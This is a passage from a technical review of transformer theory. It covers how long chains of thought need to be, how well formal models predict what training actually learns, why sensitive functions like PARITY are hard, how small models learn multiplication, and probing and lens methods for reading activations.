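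Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer can simulate any Boolean circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one per gate. The positional encoding at each step holds the type of the next gate and the addresses of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values and the MLP combines them. For a circuit that computes "not x₁, and x₂" with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the model writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. The positional encodings store the circuit, so each input length may need a different model. The result therefore covers every problem with polynomial-size circuits, including some outside P.

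Positional information is essential here. Ahvonen and colleagues study encoder–decoder transformers that also have a fixed number of bits per number but lack positional encodings. Even with unlimited written steps, these recognise only star-free languages in which the order of symbols doesn't matter. If they never stop, they eventually repeat a cycle of distinct tokens.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that longer chains make more problems solvable. For any reasonable budget r(n) of at least n steps, and any ε > 0, some problem is solvable with about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with r(n). The simulations above give only a much coarser result, that t⁹ steps solve more problems than t. To sharpen it, they show that if raising the exponent from 1 to 1.01 added nothing, then raising it from 1.01 to 1.02 would add nothing either. Repeating this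 until the exponent reached 9 would contradict the coarser result. The proof shows that such problems exist, but not whether they include any that people care about.

### How many steps particular problems need

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum chain lengths for models in which each head copies one position. If the chain grows more slowly than the input, setting a small share of the input bits in the right way determines every written token, and therefore the answer. The parity of a string isn't determined until every bit is set, so PARITY needs a chain proportional to the input length n. The same theorem applies to MAJORITY, since setting a tenth of the bits can't determine which value is more common.

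Finding the median of n numbers and computing the middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers also require a chain whose length is proportional to n. Computing the whole product takes about n log n steps with a method based on the Fourier transform and about n² with the method taught in schools. Amiri and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on binary multiplication with up to 16 digits. The models failed to generalise without a chain but succeeded at all lengths with the n log n chain.

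These bounds do not rule out shortening a chain by a constant factor. Amiri and colleagues' transformers still succeeded on PARITY, with strings of up to 500 bits, when they wrote only about every third running parity.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) derives minimum chain lengths from BAPO, which limits how much information can pass from earlier to later text. The proofs construct two inputs that have different answers but that the model cannot distinguish at any step, so it writes the same chain for both. With fixed bandwidth, MAJORITY needs a number of tokens proportional to n, as does deciding whether two earlier numbers and the last one add up to a multiple of a given number. Deciding whether a path exists in a graph needs a number proportional to the number of edges. Following a series of pointers is also too hard for a single BAPO step, but the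 number of tokens it needs depends only on how many pointers must be followed.

The minimum lengths depend heavily on the formal model:

| Task | Hard attention | BAPO | Softmax with log n precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Proportional to n | No chain needed | No chain needed |
| MAJORITY | Proportional to n | At least proportional to n | No chain needed |
| Path in a graph | Edges × log(nodes) | At least proportional to edges | More than log n, unless L = NL |

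The theorem that PARITY needs a long chain of thought is about hard attention and doesn't carry over to softmax transformers. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another type of transformer could learn to solve these problems with much shorter chains.

Tomlinson and colleagues also measured how much reasoning text frontier models produce. GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in proportion to the input on all three of their BAPO-hard tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced even more, and small reasoning budgets made performance much worse. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a model that copied the input before answering would show the same growth.

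### Padding, loops and deeper networks

Padding tokens don't carry results back to the first layer, so they can't take a transformer with a fixed number of layers beyond TC0. Amiri and colleagues proved that, in a hard-attention model, a chain made only of dots must be longer than any polynomial in n to solve PARITY on n bits, whereas a chain of running parities needs only n tokens.

Extra depth helps much more. A network can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 permutations and 20 for a million. A network whose depth grows like log n can therefore do the task without any written steps.

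Looping adds depth without adding weights by running the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Svete and colleagues proved that a padded transformer that loops about (log n)ᵈ times, with growing precision, solves exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class for circuits with majority gates and depth proportional to (log n)ᵈ. With fixed precision, the equivalent circuits have no majority gates. Looping about log n times is enough to recognize all regular languages and to find paths in graphs. But no fixed power of log n is known to be enough to solve every problem in P, which chains of thought of polynomial length can do.

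Because log n grows slowly, the theorems also have limited application to real models. If each round of pairing took two layers, a 64-layer network could in principle compose 2³² permutations, or about four billion. So if a model of that depth fails on fifty permutations, the cause is something other than its fixed number of layers.

### When written reasoning helps in practice

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tested whether written reasoning helps most on problems with many dependent steps. Three models answered 800 questions from each of five benchmarks, except HumanEval, which has 164. They answered each question once directly and once after reasoning for up to 2,048 tokens. Direct answers could use up to 32 tokens, or 64 on MATH and 256 on HumanEval. The table gives the percentage correct without and with written reasoning.

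| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

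In a plan registered in May 2026, when some results were already in, Kurtulush predicted that reasoning would help on mathematics and might hurt on knowledge questions. Reasoning did help on mathematics, but it did not significantly hurt on knowledge questions. The only significant harm was to the smallest model's programs, and Kurtulush does not explain why.

On MATH, the 32-billion-parameter model's direct accuracy fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on those with seven or more, while its accuracy with reasoning fell only from 88.3% to 82.7%. Reasoning still raised accuracy by 60 to 65 points when the names and numbers in the GSM8K problems were changed, so memorised answers don't explain the effect. The equivalent breakdown for HumanEval can't be right as printed, because it implies a direct accuracy of about 16%, while the main results give 62.2%.

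This is good evidence that writing helps on multi-step arithmetic, but it doesn't confirm the complexity theory. Kurtulush labels GSM8K and MATH "P-complete", meaning among the hardest problems in P. But GSM8K problems take two to eight steps of arithmetic, and any fixed number of such steps can be done in TC0. The two conditions also differ in total computation, as Kurtulush acknowledges.

The paper also states that transformers are "provably unable to compute parity regardless of scale", which is false as a general statement. It cites a 2020 theorem by Hahn about hard attention, which Hahn extended to soft attention only under smoothness assumptions. Amiri and colleagues cite softmax constructions that compute PARITY, and say the practical difficulty is learning it. Kurtulush also uses the theorem to explain ARC-Challenge, where it does not apply. The paper labels those questions "sparse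 parity", which involves only a few of the bits, and a model used to check the labels gave the same label for just 1.5% of the questions.

### What a sufficient chain doesn't guarantee

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find weights that write a sufficient chain, even when such weights exist. On HumanEval, the smallest model had eight times as many tokens available but got far fewer programs right, which shows that having more tokens to reason with isn't enough on its own.

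The theorems also don't require the written text to mean what it appears to mean. A model could solve PARITY by writing the opposite of each running parity, so that for 1011 it writes 0, 0, 1, 0 and then answers 1. This method is just as reliable, but anyone who took the chain at face value would misread every step. And when a single pass is enough to solve the problem, the answer may not depend on the chain. Erasing the chain, as in *Ceiling of a Task*, can show that the answer depends on it, but the result would be the same for a model that used the inverted code.

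## Testing whether training finds what theory allows

Researchers have to train and test models to find out whether training reaches the weights that theorists construct. No experiment can contradict a correct theorem, so they first need to turn it into a prediction that could fail. Altabaa and colleagues did this in October 2026 for seven theories. Six are the formal models compared earlier (star-free languages, AC0, TC0, C-RASP, MPC and BAPO). The seventh, Sensitivity, is a theory of learning based on how often changing one input bit changes the answer.

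### From a theorem to a prediction

Take the theorem that idealised transformers with unique hard attention can't compute MAJORITY at every length. Altabaa and colleagues got a testable prediction from it by treating the formal model as a description of real transformers. They labelled a task easy if the formal model can do it and hard if it can't. Then they kept the size of a real model fixed, made the inputs longer, and checked whether it still reached the pass mark of 90% of the way from chance to perfect. (On eight-bit MAJORITY, always answering "yes" is right 64% of the time, because they counted ties as a majority, so the pass mark there is about 96%.)

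They applied all this to 19 tasks, including functions of bits, looking up an item by its position, binary addition, matching brackets, and finding paths in graphs. They proved new results where the literature had gaps.

For tests at the training length, they used a transformer with four layers and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. In each run, they trained it on inputs of a single size, from 8 to 256, and tested it on fresh inputs of the same size. Training sets had between 256 and 65,536 examples, and every run took 2,048 training steps. A task counted as easy if any of the 25 runs at size 256 passed.

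For tests on longer inputs, they trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, eight times the longest training input. They tried three model sizes with nine positional encodings each, and repeated every combination five times. A task counted as easy if at least one trained model passed at every size.

They also gave the tasks to GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning disabled and three solved examples in the prompt. For these models, they counted a task as easy if any of the five passed at size 128.

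All these rules use the best result, so a task can count as "easy" on very little evidence. For example, the models had to learn the parity of two or three bits at fixed positions that were not given in the prompt. This task counted as easy, although no more than one run in 25 succeeded at sizes of 64 and above.

### How the theories scored

The table shows how many outcomes each theory predicted correctly. The bottom row gives the score for calling every task hard without using any theory.

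| Theory | Training length (19 tasks) | Training length, only the 9 tasks Sensitivity covers | Longer inputs (16 tasks) | Pretrained models (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Star-free | 15 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| AC0 | 12 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| BAPO | 12 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| TC0 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| MPC | 10 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | 11 | 4 | 10 | 15 |

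Sensitivity covers only nine of the tasks, so its raw count at the training length is the lowest of any theory, at 6 against 10 for TC0. On those nine tasks, it beats TC0 by 6 to 5. The raw counts are also higher for theories that predict that most tasks are hard, because 11 of the 19 tasks turned out to be hard. TC0 and MPC do slightly worse than the bottom row, and on the pretrained models every theory does much worse than that row.

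Small differences in these scores don't mean much. Several tasks are near-duplicates, such as finding paths in directed and undirected graphs, so a theory that is wrong about one tends to be wrong about the other.

Across all seven theories, the label "hard" was right at the training length in 34 of 40 cases (85%) and "easy" in 47 of 83 (57%). Part of this gap comes from the mix of tasks, since random labels would have been right about 57% of the time for "hard" and 43% for "easy". The rest has to do with the reasons behind the labels. If no weights can do a task, training can't find any that do, so a good reason for calling a task hard also applies to trained models. A task may be called easy because a theorist built weights by hand that can do it, but there is no particular reason to expect training to find them. Under TC0, "easy" is a weaker claim still, because it means only that the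 upper bound doesn't rule the task out. TC0 labels 17 of the 19 tasks easy, but only 8 of those turned out to be easy.

### Tasks that break the theories

The small transformers succeed on MAJORITY, even though Star-free, AC0 and BAPO all classify it as hard. These classifications are wrong because they assume hard attention, whereas real heads can take averages.

C-RASP has the opposite weakness, since transformers can learn a task that it can't express. In one-hop induction, the model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and return the symbol after it. For "c a b d a", the answer is "b". Altabaa and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program can do this, because C-RASP can count symbols but can't search for one that matches. Yet 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding they tested succeeded on inputs up to size 256. The models succeeded on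 the two-hop version only at size 8 and never succeeded on the three-hop version.

One bracket task was also wrongly classed as easy under C-RASP. A program can check whether brackets of a single type match by counting them, however deeply they nest, but the models in the training-length tests passed only up to size 64. Those models all used rotary positional encoding, a standard method that rotates queries and keys according to their position. In the tests on longer inputs, a model with no positional encoding passed up to size 256. So training can find the counting method, though it did in only one of the five runs with this setup.

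TC0, MPC and BAPO all label PARITY easy, but the transformers failed to fit even their training data. With eight bits and 65,536 training examples, training accuracy was between 49.7% and 59.1% across five runs. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, so a model could have succeeded by memorising the answer for each. The theories that labelled PARITY hard were right about the outcome. But a limit on solving PARITY at every length can't explain a failure on 256 strings, so the problem must lie in training.

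The same is true of checking whether a list of edges contains a particular one. The small transformers failed when they got feedback only on the final answer. When Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and gave feedback on every edge, the models passed at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. But this changed two things at once, and putting the question first makes the task easier on its own, because the model can compare each edge with the question as it processes the list.

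Failures in pretrained models also have other causes, since these models failed at MAJORITY, which much smaller transformers learned. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at every size up to 128.

### Average sensitivity

PARITY and MAJORITY differ in how much the answer depends on each bit. The sensitivity of a function at a given string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of length n. For three bits there are eight strings:

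| Number of 1s | Strings | Flips that change PARITY | Flips that change MAJORITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | | 3 | 1.5 |

For example, flipping either 0 in 001 creates a majority of 1s, but flipping the 1 leaves the majority unchanged. Six of the eight strings have two bits that change MAJORITY when flipped, so the average is 6 × 2 / 8 = 1.5.

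PARITY's average sensitivity on n bits is always n, while MAJORITY's grows like the square root of n, so the gap widens with length. At 101 bits, the averages are 101 for PARITY and about 8 for MAJORITY. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1 at every length. Under the Sensitivity theory, a task is hard when its average sensitivity grows in proportion to n.

### Why sensitive functions are hard to train

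*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) proved that transformers computing highly sensitive functions are brittle. Attention takes averages, so if a head spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 bits, flipping one bit changes its output by only 0.001. The later layers have to amplify that difference enormously to give a different answer after each flip.

A transformer can amplify it with large weights or with layer normalisation. This operation divides a vector by the standard deviation of its entries, so it multiplies the vector by a huge factor when the entries are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin proved that

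C × average(B²) ≥ s/√(n log n) − H/n,

where s is the function's average sensitivity, H is the number of heads, C grows with the size of the weights, and B multiplies together the largest amplification in each layer. For PARITY, s equals n, so the right side keeps growing with length and the model needs ever more amplification or larger weights. For MAJORITY the right side stays bounded.

This amplification depends on precise weight values. A small random change to the weights usually makes the entries less equal, and most of the amplification disappears. If the correct answers are +1 and −1, then in the limit of long inputs the average squared change in the output is at least s/n minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the model's width. For PARITY, s/n is 1, the same change as if every output became 0. This bound holds however small the change in the weights, as long as the inputs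 are long enough.

Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error. A minimum is a setting of the weights where the loss is lower than at all nearby settings. Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that any minimum that computes PARITY on long strings is sharp, meaning that the loss rises steeply all around it, and isolated from other settings that compute the same function. Gradient-based training tends to find flatter minima. Even if training gets very close to a correct solution for PARITY, the remaining error in the weights will make the model fail once the strings are long enough.

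Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, and the minima for PARITY got sharper as the strings got longer. The minima for MAJORITY were orders of magnitude flatter and barely changed with length. In runs on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped just as the loss fell to zero. When the model wrote out the running parity, sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits, because each step then depends on only two bits.

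But those runs also show that transformers can learn PARITY on short strings. Hahn and Rofin discarded runs that didn't converge, but still had 39 successful ones at 25 bits. The failure at eight bits must therefore depend partly on how Altabaa and colleagues trained their models. The theorem doesn't explain that failure, because it concerns the limit of long inputs, covers only transformers without masking, and describes the minima but not the path that training takes.

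### When a learned method works on longer inputs

A model can succeed on inputs of the lengths it was trained on by using a method that fails on longer ones. Success on inputs longer than those in training is called length generalization. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that an idealised learner achieves it on every task that has a C-RASP program. Its version of C-RASP can also use some information about position, such as whether a position is odd or even and which symbol came just before it.

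For each context length n, the learner is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2. Among the transformers that fit all of these outputs, it picks the simplest or nearly the simplest. Complexity here includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly distant positions attend to each other based on position alone. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, some solution stays below a fixed complexity however long the inputs get. Only finitely many algorithms are that simple, and each wrong one fails at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to rule out every wrong algorithm, the learner's choice is correct on every input up to length n.

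Huang and colleagues also proved that some tasks have no such program. In any such program, the information that passes from the first half of an input of length 2N to the second fits into a message whose length grows only like log N. Copying an arbitrary string or adding two long numbers requires a far longer message. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?*, a 2025 paper that describes this framework, points out that transformers can still do such tasks up to any fixed length, but need a larger model or larger weights as the length grows. Training that favours simple solutions will therefore probably produce one that fails on longer inputs.

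Real training uses only a sample of inputs and doesn't search for the simplest solution, so Huang and colleagues tested the prediction on real transformers. They trained on inputs up to length 50 and tested on lengths 101 to 150. The results matched the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. The models generalised on the 13 languages with a C-RASP program and failed on the four without one. One of those four contains the strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last letter other than e is b. It includes "abee" but not "bae". A machine with two states can recognise this language, but no C-RASP program can pick out the most recent a or b.

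This also helps explain the result on one-hop induction. The extended C-RASP can do versions of induction in which every earlier match counts, but the task Altabaa and colleagues used requires finding the most recent match.

C-RASP has since become a standard tool for such predictions, according to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), which also describes an extension to vocabularies that keep growing. But the theorem doesn't give the length at which generalisation begins, so a failure can always be blamed on training inputs that were too short. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a proof that no algorithm can compute this length for C-RASP in general.

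PARITY restricted to strings with at most 50 ones is an apparent counterexample. A C-RASP program can check whether the count is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50, yet transformers trained on this task don't generalise to longer strings. Zetzsche and colleagues suggest that the program's size is the reason. For two restricted forms of C-RASP, they proved that the number of training examples that suffices grows at most exponentially with program size. The program for restricted PARITY grows in proportion to the cap on the number of ones. A program that checks whether there are more than k ones only has to store k, which takes about log k bits, and transformers generalise almost perfectly on that task. The explanation fits these results, but the bound is only an upper limit on the number of examples needed, so it doesn't prove that restricted PARITY needs that many.

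### Why a small transformer fails to learn multiplication

Multiplication shows what a failure of learning looks like inside a model. Bai and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and four heads to multiply two four-digit numbers. They call their baseline "fine-tuning", but they trained these models from scratch. The training set had 80,800 examples, about 0.1% of all possible pairs. The models read and wrote every number starting from the ones digit.

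The table works through one of their examples, 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. The running sum for each column adds the products of all the digit pairs in that column to the carry from the column before. The last digit of this sum is the answer digit, and the rest is the next carry.

| Answer digit | Digit products | Their sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (ones) | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
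| 2nd | 1×1, 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 3rd | 1×0, 3×1, 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 4th | 1×5, 3×0, 3×1, 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
| 5th | 3×5, 3×0, 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 6th | 3×5, 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 7th | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 8th | None | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With ordinary training, the model got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the complete answers. It quickly learned the first, second and eighth digits, and later the third, but never the fourth to seventh. Training for 60 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 13 didn't help, and neither did a model with 12 layers and eight heads. But Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a much larger model, with two billion parameters, reached 95% after fine-tuning.

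The method that succeeded, implicit chain of thought, starts with training examples that include the written working. It then removes eight tokens from the start of the working after each epoch, until only the question and the answer remain. The resulting model got all 1,000 test multiplication problems right without writing any steps.

Bai and colleagues then compared the two models' internals. They changed individual digits of the question and found that the successful model's middle answer digits responded to every digit they depend on, while the failed model's responded to only some. A probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from activations, also recovered the running sum much more accurately from the successful model.

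The successful model's attention shows how it combines the digits. In the first layer, heads attend to pairs of digits and store information about their product at an earlier position in the text. The second layer then reads the information required from those positions. For the third answer digit, for instance, two first-layer heads store two of the required products at the position of the second number's hundreds digit, and a second-layer head reads them from there.

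To test whether the model had failed because it lacked the running sum, Bai and colleagues repeated ordinary training with a linear readout attached to two heads in the second layer. They penalised the model whenever this readout got the running sum wrong. The two-layer model then reached 99% accuracy, without any written working in its training data.

This is strong evidence that the original failure came from training rather than from the architecture. It doesn't show that a missing running sum was the only obstacle, since an extra signal at every digit might also help in other ways. The repaired model also didn't copy the other model's method exactly, since one of its heads attends to all the relevant digits at once. Finally, the repair requires knowing in advance which intermediate quantity the model should compute, and nobody knows that for most of what language models do.

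*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the layout of the problem instead. If the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. But the grid already pairs up the digits, which the transformer had to learn to do with attention. The two explanations are compatible. When the digits come in a line, the model has to learn which ones to pair, and ordinary training didn't teach it to do so.

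## Reading what an activation contains

Probes like the one Bai and colleagues used to look for the running sum take little compute to train, but their results are easy to misread. A flexible enough probe can find almost any quantity in an activation, even one the model never computes.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model tracks if a sentence's subject is singular or plural. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the model needs this information to predict "are", because the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. The researcher runs the model on several thousand such sentences and saves the residual stream at the last word before the verb, at a layer about halfway through the network. The researcher then labels each saved vector 1 for a plural subject or 0 for a singular one.

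A linear probe turns a vector h into a probability, p = σ(w · h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to the labels, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

The test sentences need nouns and sentence patterns that don't occur in the training set. If "keys" appears in both sets, the probe can succeed by matching that word to its label from training. If most of the plural subjects come from one template, it can detect the template instead. The nearest noun should also be plural as often after singular subjects as after plural ones, or the probe can use that noun's number instead of the subject's.

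A linear probe's accuracy on its training set means very little, because when each vector has 4,096 numbers, the probe can usually fit 4,097 examples perfectly even if their labels are random.

Test accuracy needs baselines too. One is the score from always guessing the more common label. Another, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is the score of the same probe fitted to random representations, such as the activations of an untrained model. Attention heads with random weights still copy some information about earlier words to later positions, so a probe can beat guessing even when the model is untrained.

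### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also score well because it is good at memorising. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. The researcher assigns each word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. In a part-of-speech task, for example, "dog" might always be labelled "verb". Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

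Suppose a probe with a hidden layer gets 95% accuracy on part of speech and 80% on random labels. Its selectivity is 15 points, and much of the 95% could be memorisation. If a linear probe gets 92% and 55%, its selectivity is 37 points, so its result is better evidence that the activations encode part of speech, despite the lower accuracy.

This control requires the same words in the training and test sets. A probe can't predict the random label of a word it hasn't seen, so on held-out words even a probe that memorises all its training labels scores at chance on the control task. Holding out words is the stronger safeguard, and control tasks help mainly when that isn't possible.

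### Different prompts leave different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved a theorem in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that makes flexible probes even harder to interpret. If a transformer starts from random weights and trains for any finite number of gradient steps, then with probability one, no two different prompts that fit in its context window give the same final vector at the last position. The theorem assumes step sizes below 1 and a smooth nonlinear function in the MLP, which excludes ReLU.

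The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve on a page has no area. A counterexample rules out the first case by choosing weights that make an attention head attend to the first position where the prompts differ and copy what is there. Random starting weights therefore give the two prompts different final vectors with probability one. A gradient step can't map a region with volume into a set with no volume, so the result still holds after training.

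To test this, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no matches in any model or layer they tested. They counted two vectors as a match if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart.

Real models use finite-precision arithmetic, though. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ values, while a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 2⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must share a final vector. The tests suggest that such collisions are too rare to matter in practice, but the theorem can't rule them out.

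Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations. Masking lets their algorithm work from left to right. Once it has recovered the earlier tokens, it tries candidates for the next one until the vector at that position matches. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, taking 28 seconds each on average. The algorithm needs the vectors at every position. The last vector alone identifies the prompt in principle, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats recovering the prompt as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to the model's output probabilities.

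This is a problem for probing. GPT-5.2, for example, answered 10314 when asked for 127 × 82. If the theorem applies to that model, its final vector identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the correct product, 10414. Some function therefore maps the vector to 10414, even though the model answered incorrectly. The same is true of any other quantity that the prompt determines, so we learn little about the model from the fact that an activation contains a particular piece of information.

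Barez and colleagues write that a probe's low accuracy suggests the information is absent or the probe is too weak. Under the theorem, information that the prompt determines is never absent, so a probe that fails to find it must be too weak or have been trained on too few examples.

### Information that a simple probe can use

A more useful question is how much a simple probe can extract. Usable information, or V-information, measures this for a chosen family of probes V:

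I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h).

H_V(y) is the lowest average loss any probe in V can reach without the activation h, and H_V(y | h) is the lowest with it. The loss on each example is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. For a yes-or-no label that is "yes" half the time, the lowest average loss without the activation is 1 bit. If the best linear probe always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its loss is about 0.15 bits, so the activation holds about 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits of usable information.

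The choice of V can change the result completely. Suppose an activation consists of two random bits, and y is their parity. The two bits determine y, so the activation contains 1 bit of ordinary information about it. But the best a linear probe can do is give each answer a probability of 0.5, so the linearly usable information is zero. If the next layer computes the parity and writes it as a third number, a linear probe can read it, and the linearly usable information rises to 1 bit. Processing can't create ordinary information about y, but it can make information easier to use, which is much of what a network's layers do.

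This also clarifies what Bai and colleagues found. The digits in the question determine the running sum in both of their models, but a linear probe could easily read it only from the model that could multiply. A linear probe may still miss information that later layers can use, because an MLP can compute nonlinear functions such as the parity of two bits.

Barez and colleagues describe a related measure, minimum description length, which accounts for both the probe's complexity and its accuracy. A quantity counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it. None of these measures shows that the model uses the quantity, because showing that requires changing the activation.

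### From an activation to a list of words

A probe needs labelled examples and predicts only the quantity its designer chose. A lens instead maps any activation to a ranking of the whole vocabulary, which can reveal things nobody thought to look for.

The simplest method is the logit lens. It takes the vector h at a middle layer, skips the later layers, and applies the model's final steps to get softmax(W_U norm(h)), where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. This works well near the end of the network, but earlier layers may represent the same concepts along different directions, in which case the readout is gibberish.

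The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a matrix A and a vector b for each layer. Training adjusts them so that the distribution softmax(W_U(Ah + b)) matches the model's final output as closely as possible. However, because the lens is trained to predict the answer, it tends to show the answer rather than the steps that led to it.

Researchers at Anthropic introduced a third option in July 2026, the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect of a small change. (The title compares their findings to a theory of human consciousness, but the measurements don't depend on that comparison.) If the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly, the final vector at the same or a later position t′ changes too. The matrix that relates the two changes is the Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′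 / ∂h_ℓ,t. The lens averages it over prompts and over all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with the readout softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues computed J from 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, though a J computed from as few as ten passages outperformed the other two lenses.

The Jacobian for a single prompt mixes two things: the tendency of a concept to make the model say its name, and whatever this prompt does with the concept. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" also makes "eight" more likely. Averaging over many texts removes most of the second kind of effect, as these made-up numbers illustrate:

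| Text in which "spider" gets stronger | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "eight" | Effect on "web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about legs | +1 | +3 | 0 |
| A description of a garden | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| A film review | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, measured this cancellation in the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. They gave it a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Across 39 layers, most of the averaged effect had cancelled, and the lens's top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. The lens still showed the concept "Italy", which the riddle never names.

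Including later positions matters because a model often represents a concept well before it outputs the word for it. After "Michael Jordan", "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well appear soon. The logit lens covers only the next token. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, versions of the Jacobian lens limited to the current position score only slightly better than the logit lens.

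The lenses gave different results on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a prompt whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken intermediate step is Mars. Depths are percentages of the way through the network.

| Lens | Map applied to h | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | Fragments below a depth of 58%, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned | A and b, trained to match the output | "red" from 38% onward |
| Jacobian | Average Jacobian J | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

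In the early layers, the tuned lens's matrix has almost no effect, and the lens's advantage in predicting the output comes from b, which is the same for every input. The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, but it was the best at finding known intermediate steps on all six sets of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues tried.

The difference also shows up in a much smaller model. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applies the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B on a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, then words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

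### Swapping and suppressing what the lens finds

Each row of W_U J is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to test whether the concepts they had read from the activation affect the model's answer. To replace "spider" with "ant", they measured how much of each direction the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest unchanged. If the directions are perpendicular and the amounts are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant", the new amounts are 0.5 for "spider" and 3 for "ant".

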